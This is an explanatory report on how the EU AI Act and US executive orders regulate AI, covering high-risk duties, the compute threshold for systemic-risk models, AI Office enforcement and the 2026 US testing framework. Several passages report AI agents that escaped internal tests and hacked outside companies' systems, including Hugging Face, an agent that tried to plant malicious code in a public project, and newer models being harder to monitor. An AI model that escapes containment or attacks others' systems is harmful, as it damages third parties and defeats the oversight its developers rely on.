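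The high-risk duties of both companies apply from December 2, 2027. A large exception covers systems already on the market. If the US company first sells this version in the EU in June 2027, it can keep selling identical copies after the deadline without meeting the high-risk requirements, and the German employer could buy one in 2028. The exception ends when the company significantly changes the design. Developers update AI products often, so the exception may not last long. If the employer is a public authority, the US company and the employer must both comply by August 2, 2030, even if the design never changes.

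### Uses that companies must disclose, and everything else

Article 50 applies where people might not realise they are dealing with AI. A company that offers a customer-service chatbot must design it so that users know it is a machine, unless this is obvious. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake, such as a realistic fake video of a politician, must generally disclose that the content is artificial. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that software can detect.

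These duties have applied since August 2, 2026. The Commission published guidelines on them only on July 20 (Piñeiro, 2026, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*). Providers whose generators were already on the market had until December 2 to start marking the output (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026).

An AI system can be subject to both disclosure and high-risk requirements. If the US company added a chatbot to interview applicants, it would already have to make clear to them that they were talking to a machine, and from December 2027 it would also have to meet the high-risk requirements.

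The last category covers all AI systems that the other tests leave out. Spam filters and the AI that controls video game opponents are typical examples, and neither needs a technical file or a conformity assessment. Providers and deployers must still take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. The original Act required them to ensure a sufficient level of understanding, but the Digital Omnibus removed that standard. Data protection and consumer law still apply to these systems.

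### Fines for AI systems

Article 99 sets three maximum fines. For a large company, each is a fixed sum or a percentage of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

| Breach | Maximum fine | Maximum for a firm with a turnover of €2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | €35 million or 7% | €140 million |
| Most other duties, including those for high-risk systems | €15 million or 3% | €60 million |
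| Incorrect or misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% | €20 million |

If the US company had this turnover and sold its software without managing the risks, it could be fined up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure is the limit, so a start-up with a turnover of €10 million would pay at most €300,000 for the same breach.

National authorities impose most of these fines. But if the US company, or another firm in its group, had also built the general-purpose model inside the software, the AI Office would supervise the company instead, while German authorities would still supervise the employer. The AI Office can add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until a company complies. For a company with an annual turnover of €2 billion, that is up to about €274,000 a day.

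### The dispute over the Digital Omnibus

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, and it became law about eight months later. It postponed the duties for Annex III uses from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028.

Supporters of the delay argue that companies could not yet know how to comply. The technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were both late. The Commission's guidelines on which systems are high-risk were due in February 2026 but appeared in draft only in May. More than 110 EU businesses had lobbied for a two-year pause, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) cites a Commission estimate that compliance costs between €23,850 and €40,400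 for certain high-risk systems. A vendor can spread that cost over many customers, but a company that had to guess at the requirements might pay it again if it guessed wrong.

The Commission also expected savings for business. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* reports projected savings of up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. That figure covers a wider package that also changes data protection and cybersecurity law, so it is a poor guide to the savings from this delay.

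AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* reports that the consumer organisation BEUC criticised the deal for leaving people with less protection, while the industry groups CCIA and DIGITALEUROPE wanted deeper simplification. An applicant whom software wrongly rejects in early 2027 can still use data protection and anti-discrimination law. But the Commission justifies the AI Act by arguing that existing laws are not enough, partly because people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision.

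Parliament and the Council resisted some of the Commission's proposed cuts. They restored the duty to register systems in the EU database, for example, and added the ban on nudification apps.

The missing standards and authorities are a good reason to start later, but a much weaker reason to exempt systems that reach the market before then. Under the original date, a hiring tool that first went on sale in early 2027 would have had to comply. Now it can stay exempt long after the standards exist, as long as its design does not change significantly. Vendors therefore have a reason to launch products before December 2027 and then avoid major redesigns, even ones that would make the products safer.

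### Whether intended use suits general-purpose AI

Critics of the high-risk category argue that sorting systems by intended use makes little sense for general-purpose AI. The US company built its software for hiring, so its category is clear. A general chatbot can rank CVs, but it can also write code and plan holidays, and its developer may not have had hiring in mind.

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, if a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding hiring in the terms of service is not enough if the company's advertising shows the chatbot sorting job applicants. This prevents providers from avoiding the rules simply by leaving a product's purpose vague. However, a strict reading could make many popular chatbots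 high-risk, so providers have a strong incentive to exclude hiring and similar uses clearly in all their materials.

If a provider does so and the German employer uses the chatbot to rank applicants anyway, the employer can become the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the system's purpose. It would then have to take all seven steps above, including showing that the training data were suitable, although it has never seen them. The original provider must normally help a new provider with documents and technical access, but not if it has clearly specified that others must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The law therefore puts the duties on a company that probably cannot fulfil them, so the realistic way to comply is to buy a purpose-built tool.

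AI agents raise a similar problem, because a developer could split a high-risk task among several components that each look harmless. The draft guidelines treat linked components as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose. An agent that collects CVs, a second that summarises them and a third that recommends whom to interview would count as one hiring system. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission intends to adopt a final version of the guidelines by the end of 2026, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy.

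The criticism is strongest for harms that are mostly unrelated to a system's intended use. In the July 2026 incident at AISI, an AI agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. Annex III does not list writing software as a use, so a coding agent with the same abilities would normally not be classed as high-risk, however dangerous it was. The ban on nudification apps partly avoids this problem because it also covers what a system foreseeably produces without adequate safeguards. For hacking and other dangerous capabilities, the AI Act relies on its separate duties for general-purpose models.

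## How the AI Act regulates the most capable models

If a model has a dangerous ability, such as finding unknown flaws in software, so does every product that companies build on it. Those companies can do little to reduce the danger, because usually only the model's developer has the training data, the internal test results and the ability to retrain the model. The AI Act therefore has separate rules for general-purpose models, which apply to developers however their customers use the models.

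According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), all these developers must document their models, give information to authorities and to companies that build on the models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of models with systemic risk have further duties, mostly about safety.

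### Systemic risk and the 10²⁵ threshold

Article 3(65) of the Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could foreseeably harm health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through products built on the models.

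According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model enters this category if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it. Because capabilities are hard to measure directly, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations (basic calculations such as additions or multiplications) to train it. The 2023 US order had a reporting threshold ten times as high.

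Developers usually estimate the number of operations with a simple formula:

**operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens**

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, so the presumption applies.

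| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | No |
| 200 billion | 8 trillion | 9.6 × 10²⁴ | No |
| 200 billion | 15 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

The total also includes compute used for later improvements before release, such as fine-tuning. If the developer of the second model in the table used 10% more compute for these, the total would rise to about 1.06 × 10²⁵ and the presumption would apply.

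The Commission can designate a smaller model on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise it. According to *CHAPTER V*, law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of these articles, the model's capabilities or impact must be equivalent to those of a model that qualifies on capability. The criteria include test results and the number of users. For example, the Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Commission can also change the 10²⁵ threshold as technology improves, without a new law.

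### Why training compute is an imperfect measure of danger

Training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, is convenient for regulators because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and an authority can check the estimate against records of the chips used. Capability tests have to wait until the model exists. But compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and the threshold can miss dangerous models.

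DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. The model was nonetheless competitive with leading American models at the time.

Training also becomes more efficient every year. If the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves each year, a capability that took 4 × 10²⁵ operations in 2024 would take 10²⁵ in 2026 and 5 × 10²⁴ in 2027. The presumption would not apply to the 2027 model, even though it would be just as dangerous.

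Some danger also arises after training. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) acknowledges that models below the state of the art may pose systemic risks through their reach, scalability or scaffolding. Scaffolding is software that gives a model tools, memory and a way to work through long tasks. It can turn a chatbot into an agent that breaks into networks. Giving a model more computing power while it answers can have a similar effect.

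The threshold can also capture too many models, because one that passed it in 2023 may be far weaker than the leading models of 2026. The developer of such a model can contest the presumption with evidence about its capabilities, as the law blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025) explains.

The threshold is therefore a reasonable first filter, as long as the Commission corrects the resulting misclassifications. To do that, the Commission needs staff who can judge what a model can do.

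### What the developer must do

Suppose a company in San Francisco plans to train a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens and sell it in the EU.

The company must first notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will meet the condition. It chooses the model's size and training data in advance, so it will normally know before training ends. If the company does not notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model as posing systemic risk, according to Hannes Snellman's text of Article 52. The company can argue in its notification that the model poses no systemic risk, but the full duties still apply if the Commission rejects the argument.

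Next, the company must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods. These include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do something dangerous, such as break into a practice network or help someone culture a pathogen. The company must document the results.

The provider must then assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level that stem from the model's development, sale or use. It might train the model to refuse certain requests, filter the model's answers, or offer the most dangerous abilities only to vetted customers. The Act does not prescribe any of these measures or define how much risk is acceptable.

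The company must report serious incidents and possible remedies to the AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate. OpenAI notified the EU under the Act after its agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

Throughout, the company must protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack. A thief who copied the model's parameters could run it without the company's safeguards.

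A developer does not need the European Commission's approval to release a model. Developers that had models on the EU market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to bring those models into compliance.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act leaves a lot open, including what counts as a state-of-the-art evaluation or an undue delay. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, clarifies many of these points. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk.

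A company that signs this chapter writes a safety framework before release. The framework defines levels of risk in terms of what the model can do, and says which safeguards the company will have at each level. The company must examine at least four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

The developer goes ahead with the model only if it judges the risks acceptable, and it explains that judgement in a report to the AI Office. It must also have independent evaluators assess the model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available.

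The code also sets deadlines for the first report on a serious incident, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved.

| Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

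The Hugging Face hack would probably have had a five-day deadline.

The code's main weakness is that each company sets its own standard for acceptable risk. The AI Office can object to a lenient standard, but it has to show that the company breached the Act, because the code is voluntary.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the companies that signed. Microsoft and IBM also signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright provisions an overreach. The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included no Chinese developer.

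Meta is the most prominent company to have refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the scope of the Act. The second point has some basis, since the Act does not require outside evaluation of these models or set fixed reporting deadlines for them. The Commission can answer that a voluntary code may be more specific than the law, and that companies can comply with the Act in other ways without signing.

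Refusing to sign does not exempt Meta from the Act. Christoph notes that the Commission has promised signatories more trust, while other developers can expect more requests for information and will have to give more detail. A company that does not sign can choose its own methods but has to persuade the AI Office that they are good enough.

### Foreign developers and national security

Article 2 extends these rules to foreign developers, including those that only sell access to a model over the internet to customers in the EU. A developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it whom the AI Office can contact about compliance.

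In practice, the Commission's power over a foreign company depends on how much the company values European customers. The Commission can restrict the company's sales in the EU, but it would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no European assets. A developer can also avoid the rules by keeping a model out of the EU, although many developers prefer to run one version everywhere.

A model that a company uses only internally is harder to regulate, because the company may never have put it on the market. The Act might therefore not apply to a company's most capable model until the company starts selling it.

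The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If the San Francisco company built a separate system for a defence ministry, that system would be exempt. If it sold the same model to the ministry and to ordinary businesses, it would still have to meet its duties for the commercial model. EU countries insisted on this exclusion because national security remains their responsibility. Under the exclusion, the AI Office has no authority over some of the most dangerous uses of frontier models.

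### The AI Office's powers

The AI Office could only make informal requests until August 2, 2026. Since then, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models through the AI Office.

The European Commission can demand documents and information from a developer. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer complies, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how much access the Commission can demand. This can include the model's parameters, its source code, the computers that host it, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, which prevents the developer from learning the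 tests and preparing its next model for them.

If the Commission finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can tell the developer to comply or to reduce the risk. In the most serious cases it can restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The developer can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding. A recall works best for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, because a developer that has published the parameters cannot take back copies people have already downloaded.

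The Commission can also order interim measures before it opens a formal case, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach. This is the closest the EU comes to blocking a release in advance, but the Commission would have to know about the problem in time.

The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the safety rules or for refusing to give the Commission information or access. The maximum fine is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million for any company with a turnover of less than €500 million.

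Before it fines a company, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The company can also see the evidence against it, with protections for other firms' secrets, and can challenge a fine in the EU's courts.

### What enforcement has happened

By early December 2026, the Commission had sent several rounds of questions but had not announced any formal case, compulsory evaluation, recall or fine under these rules.

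| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 31 | Commission officials say they are in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about the hacking incidents |
| August 2 | The enforcement powers begin |
| August 24 | The AI Office sends its first formal requests for information |
| September 1 | The Commission confirms the requests at a press briefing |
| October | The AI Office sends requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents |
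| December 4 | Bloomberg reports that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies |

Foo reported the July talks for Reuters in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, dates the first requests to August. Mätzler also says that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their safety duties. Some outlets date the first requests to September because the Commission confirmed them then.

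The Commission did not name the developers that received its requests. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web, reports that there were more than 30 and describes two sets of questions, on safety and on copyright. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

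*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes two speeches in which Virkkunen described the safety questions. The questions cover security, evaluation by outsiders and how developers monitor the use of their models. One is whether developers run models in environments the models cannot break out of.

The October requests were more specific. Constantin reports from Euronews that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission has asked the two companies how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies have changed since. It has also asked about reports that new frontier models are harder to monitor. A European Commission page confirms that the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on October 9 about models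 escaping control.

The Commission has also threatened stronger action. On September 11, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In December, a spokesperson more cautiously told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources expected the formal cases to open in December or January.

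Four months is early for a fine. Christoph compares these powers with those in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened a case against the social network X within months of that law's first duties taking effect, but imposed no fines in the first year. It fined X in December 2025, about two years after opening the case. AI developers may release several generations of models in that time.

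### Whether the Act applies to models that escape during testing

The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a model on the market. Any case against OpenAI or Anthropic will have to address this exemption, because the agents escaped during internal tests. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reports that some lawmakers and legal experts doubt whether the law is adequate for such incidents and ask whether the EU should update it.

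The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as trying out an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. The agents did reach real companies' systems, but a model that escapes from a closed test does not fit this definition well.

The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires developers to assess risks that stem from the "development" of a model as well as from its sale or use. That word would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. This argument is strongest if the company already sold the model it was testing or released it later, and weakest if the company never puts the model on the market. No court has ruled on the question.

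If the exemption applies, the AI Office could still ask whether the models these companies sell in the EU have the same weaknesses. But it would have little power over the tests, during which some of the worst incidents of 2026 happened.

### Whether the AI Office has the staff and access it needs

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in June 2026, including over 40 in its safety unit. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Virkkunen gave these figures to the European Parliament and said most of the unit had technical backgrounds. In late July, The Next Web reported that the unit that enforces the rules on frontier models had 36 staff.

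If ten developers had models with systemic risk, 40 people would allow about four for each. Four people are probably enough to read safety reports and ask good questions, but very few for testing several frontier models in depth, especially when new versions appear every few months. The unit also has to study incidents and prepare legal cases against some of the world's richest companies. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation of at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, about four times the size of the safety unit.

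The Commission can hire outside evaluators, but qualified ones are scarce. Many experts on frontier models work for the companies that develop them or have contracts with those companies. When judging whether an expert is independent, the Commission must consider any contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months. This requirement protects the credibility of an evaluation but shrinks the pool of candidates.

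Before August, the EU depended on developers' goodwill for access to models. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos, a model unusually good at hacking. Pisonero Hernández reports that it also offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Anthropic could have refused ENISA access. The Commission can now compel access to a model the Act covers, but it may first have to argue about whether the Act covers an unreleased model.

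In an open letter that Uuk describes, Pour Demain and other campaign groups point out that the most demanding duties rely on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. The AI Office has the legal power to do this for models on the market, but its present staff could probably examine only a few closely at a time. For the rest, it has to rely on the developers' own reports, outside evaluators the developers choose, and whistleblowers, for whom it has set up a confidential reporting tool.

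## How US presidents have acted on AI since 2023

The European Commission can order a developer to open its models to inspectors. No US agency has an equivalent standing power over frontier models, so presidents have used powers Congress created for other purposes, such as defence production, exports and government purchasing. Where those powers don't apply, they have asked companies to cooperate.

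| Date | Action | Power used | Effect on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 2023 order | Defense Production Act | Must report very large training runs and safety test results |
| January 2025 | Order 14179 | Control of federal agencies | No new duties |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan and three orders | Control of agencies, purchasing | Must meet neutrality conditions to sell language models to agencies |
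| December 2025 | Order against state AI laws | Lawsuits, grant conditions | No new duties |
| June 2, 2026 | June 2026 order | Control of federal agencies | May give the government early access |
| June 2026 | Restrictions on two Anthropic models | Export controls | Anthropic had to block foreign users |
| 2026 | Pentagon's designation of Anthropic | Purchasing law | Anthropic can lose defence business |
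| September 2026 | White House accord | None needed | Signatories promise controls and audits |

### The 2023 order and its reporting rule

President Biden began by asking AI companies for voluntary safety commitments. Seven leading companies made them in July 2023, and eight more followed in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

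Biden's 2023 order added a binding duty by telling the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from any company training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold was only 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, presumably because a fairly small model of that kind might help someone design a pathogen. The requirement relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that, among other things, lets the government collect information from industries that matter to national defence.

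A company above the threshold had to report its training plans, its protections against theft, the results of its adversarial tests and who held the model's parameters. Owners of computing clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second had to report each cluster's location and computing power. A cluster at that threshold could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days at full speed.

The AI Act presumes that a model with 200 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens poses systemic risk, but training that model would have used less than a fifth of the compute that triggered reporting under the US executive order. Few models, if any, had crossed the US threshold by the time the order ended.

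The Commerce Department could not use these reports to delay or block a release. In September 2024 it proposed a rule requiring them every quarter, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Republican critics had argued that Biden was stretching a defence law to cover ordinary commercial research. The order's defenders could answer that the government had long used the same law to survey private industries. No court settled the question. The order depended on voluntary commitments for most of its effect on companies, as the Emirati newspaper Aletihad (2026) notes.

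### Order 14179 and the AI Action Plan

Revoking the 2023 order did not undo what agencies had already done under it. Three days after the revocation, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which told agencies to review those actions and to suspend or rescind any that hindered American leadership in AI. It also gave White House aides 180 days to write an action plan.

The US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up just after Biden signed the 2023 order, survived this review. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to focus on national security and helping American companies.

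The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. New Space Economy's *Trump Signs Executive Order to Promote Advanced AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026) lists the plan's three parts: faster innovation, domestic infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The plan consists of recommendations to agencies and has no legal force of its own. Although the administration had just ended compulsory reporting, the plan recommended that CAISI evaluate frontier models for national security risks in voluntary partnership with their developers.

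Trump signed three orders alongside the plan. One promoted exports of American AI technology, and another was meant to speed up permits for data centres. The third required agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality, so it does not bind developers that sell nothing to the government.

### The December 2025 order against state AI laws

With no federal AI law, several states passed their own. Trump said there must be "only One Rulebook" and warned that the US lead would not last if 50 states had a say in approving AI, according to National Law Review's *Trump's December Surprise Takes Aim at State AI Laws* (2025).

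A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order Trump signed that month relied on federal officials who could put pressure on states. It required the Attorney General to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Secretary to identify the laws the administration considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. Trump also asked the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission to consider steps that might override state rules, and told aides to draft a bill for Congress.

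The Justice Department has since joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). But state lawmakers in both parties told Axios they had no plans to stop passing AI laws.

The lack of a federal statute overriding state AI laws weakens the administration's legal position. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a freeze on such laws from a budget bill, so the government has to persuade judges on other grounds, such as free speech or the Constitution's protection of trade between states.

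### CAISI's testing agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first federal testing agreements in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit CAISI's new instructions. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests* reports that CAISI has completed more than 40 pre-deployment evaluations, some on models that remain unreleased. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) calls this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026) reports that the White House urged Meta in June to submit its models as well.

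Under these agreements, government scientists can study a model before customers use it. CAISI cannot make a developer sign an agreement, fix the faults it finds or postpone a launch.

Officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its reviews while agencies carried out the June 2026 order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites unnamed sources in the *Wall Street Journal*. The article also describes a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, raised these reports in a letter (Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026)). If CAISI stops publishing, researchers and foreign governments will lose one of their few sources of information about frontier models besides the developers.

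### Why Trump dropped the 90-day draft

Trump was due to sign an executive order on frontier models on May 21, 2026, with AI executives in the Oval Office. He cancelled the signing hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns (BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026)). Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (Newsday). The headline of Kahn (2026), *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, attributes the decision to industry pressure.

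The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before release. Aletihad reports that companies had pushed for 14 days, and that the 30 days in the final order were a compromise. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* notes that both versions made participation voluntary and ruled out mandatory licensing. Some officials had publicly compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves new medicines in the United States.

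The length of a voluntary review still matters if companies find it hard to refuse. Developers release new frontier models every few months, so a 90-day wait could use up much of the time a model leads the market, but a shorter review gives testers less time to find out what the model can do.

After Trump signed the shorter version, Sam Altman of OpenAI said it "gets the balance right", and Anthropic and Google also welcomed it.

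### What the June 2026 order does

The June 2026 order treats a model that can find software flaws as both a threat and a tool. If hospitals and power companies can use the model before hackers get a similar one, they can fix the flaws in their systems first. Section 3 of the White House's published text sets up a four-step process for this.

1. **Benchmark.** The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop classified tests of how well models can hack. They also decide what result makes a model a covered frontier model.
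2. **Designation.** The director of the NSA decides whether a particular model qualifies, after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. A developer can ask for a decision while the model is still in development.
3. **Early access.** The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days. The government must protect the model's confidentiality and the developer's intellectual property.
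4. **Trusted partners.** The developer and the government together choose organisations that will receive the model early, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

In the order's text, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", though news reports often describe them as coming before public release. If a company planned to give its model to selected banks on September 1 and to the public on October 15, the government could have access from August 2, 74 days before the public launch.

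The order does not specify what happens if officials find something alarming. It sets no pass mark, requires no fixes and gives no agency the power to delay a release. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Other provisions deal with cyber defence. Agencies had 30 days to form a clearinghouse where government and industry would look for software flaws, confirm them and decide which to repair first. CISA had to make it easier for states, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

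Only steps 3 and 4 depend on the developer's consent. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a US think tank, argued that the NSA can label a model using a benchmark that its developer cannot see or contest (Breaking Defense (2026)). The government shares assessments with developers only "as appropriate", and the order gives nobody a right to enforce its terms in court. The label creates no duties by itself, but the administration can use it to identify models that might justify using its other powers.

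### The restrictions on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

Less than two weeks after Trump signed the order, the administration took much stronger action against two new Anthropic models. Mythos 5 was the company's strongest model for cybersecurity, and Fable 5 was the version open to the public. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using the models, and that Anthropic took both offline days after unveiling them.

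The administration used its export control powers to ban foreign users. Congress has authorised the Commerce Department to restrict exports of sensitive technology, and sharing such technology with a foreigner inside the US can count as an export. A company with users worldwide cannot quickly check everyone's nationality, which probably explains why the ban led Anthropic to withdraw the models completely. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the ban chaotic and said it might preview how the administration would regulate AI.

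On June 26 the government allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. The same day, OpenAI said it was limiting its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers the administration had approved. OpenAI did so at the government's request, but said that such a process should not become "the long-term default" and that it expected to offer the model more widely within weeks. It released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9.

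Anthropic's models also became available again after the government worked with the company to strengthen the models' security, according to Forlini (2026) in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Forlini adds that on July 21 Google said it had given the government early access to another model, 3.5 Flash Cyber.

### The framework that followed the August deadline

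Agencies had until August 1, 2026 to design the voluntary framework. The White House said the agencies had met the deadline but declined to release the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. An official told Axios that the government doesn't have to "broadcast" a document to everyone just because it is unclassified.

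On August 4, White House staff went through the framework with companies. Forlini's sources said that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies attended. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies taking part. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in August that the agency wanted access to "all the models" but did not say which developers had joined (Defense One, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, 2026).

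The framework does not cover open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The White House told developers this on the same day that its top cyber official, Sean Cairncross, said he wanted the whole world to adopt American open-source AI (Nextgov, *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide*, 2026). The exemption spares small developers and academic users, but a check before release would matter most for these models because nobody can recall them afterwards.

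By mid-October the White House had still not published the framework. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) points out that nobody outside the process knows whether an allied government could be a trusted partner. The EU declined to comment.

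Companies outside the process have a commercial reason to complain. Firms that know the rules can plan their releases around them, and trusted partners can use powerful models before their competitors do. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that critics fear the government is quietly deciding who gets a head start.

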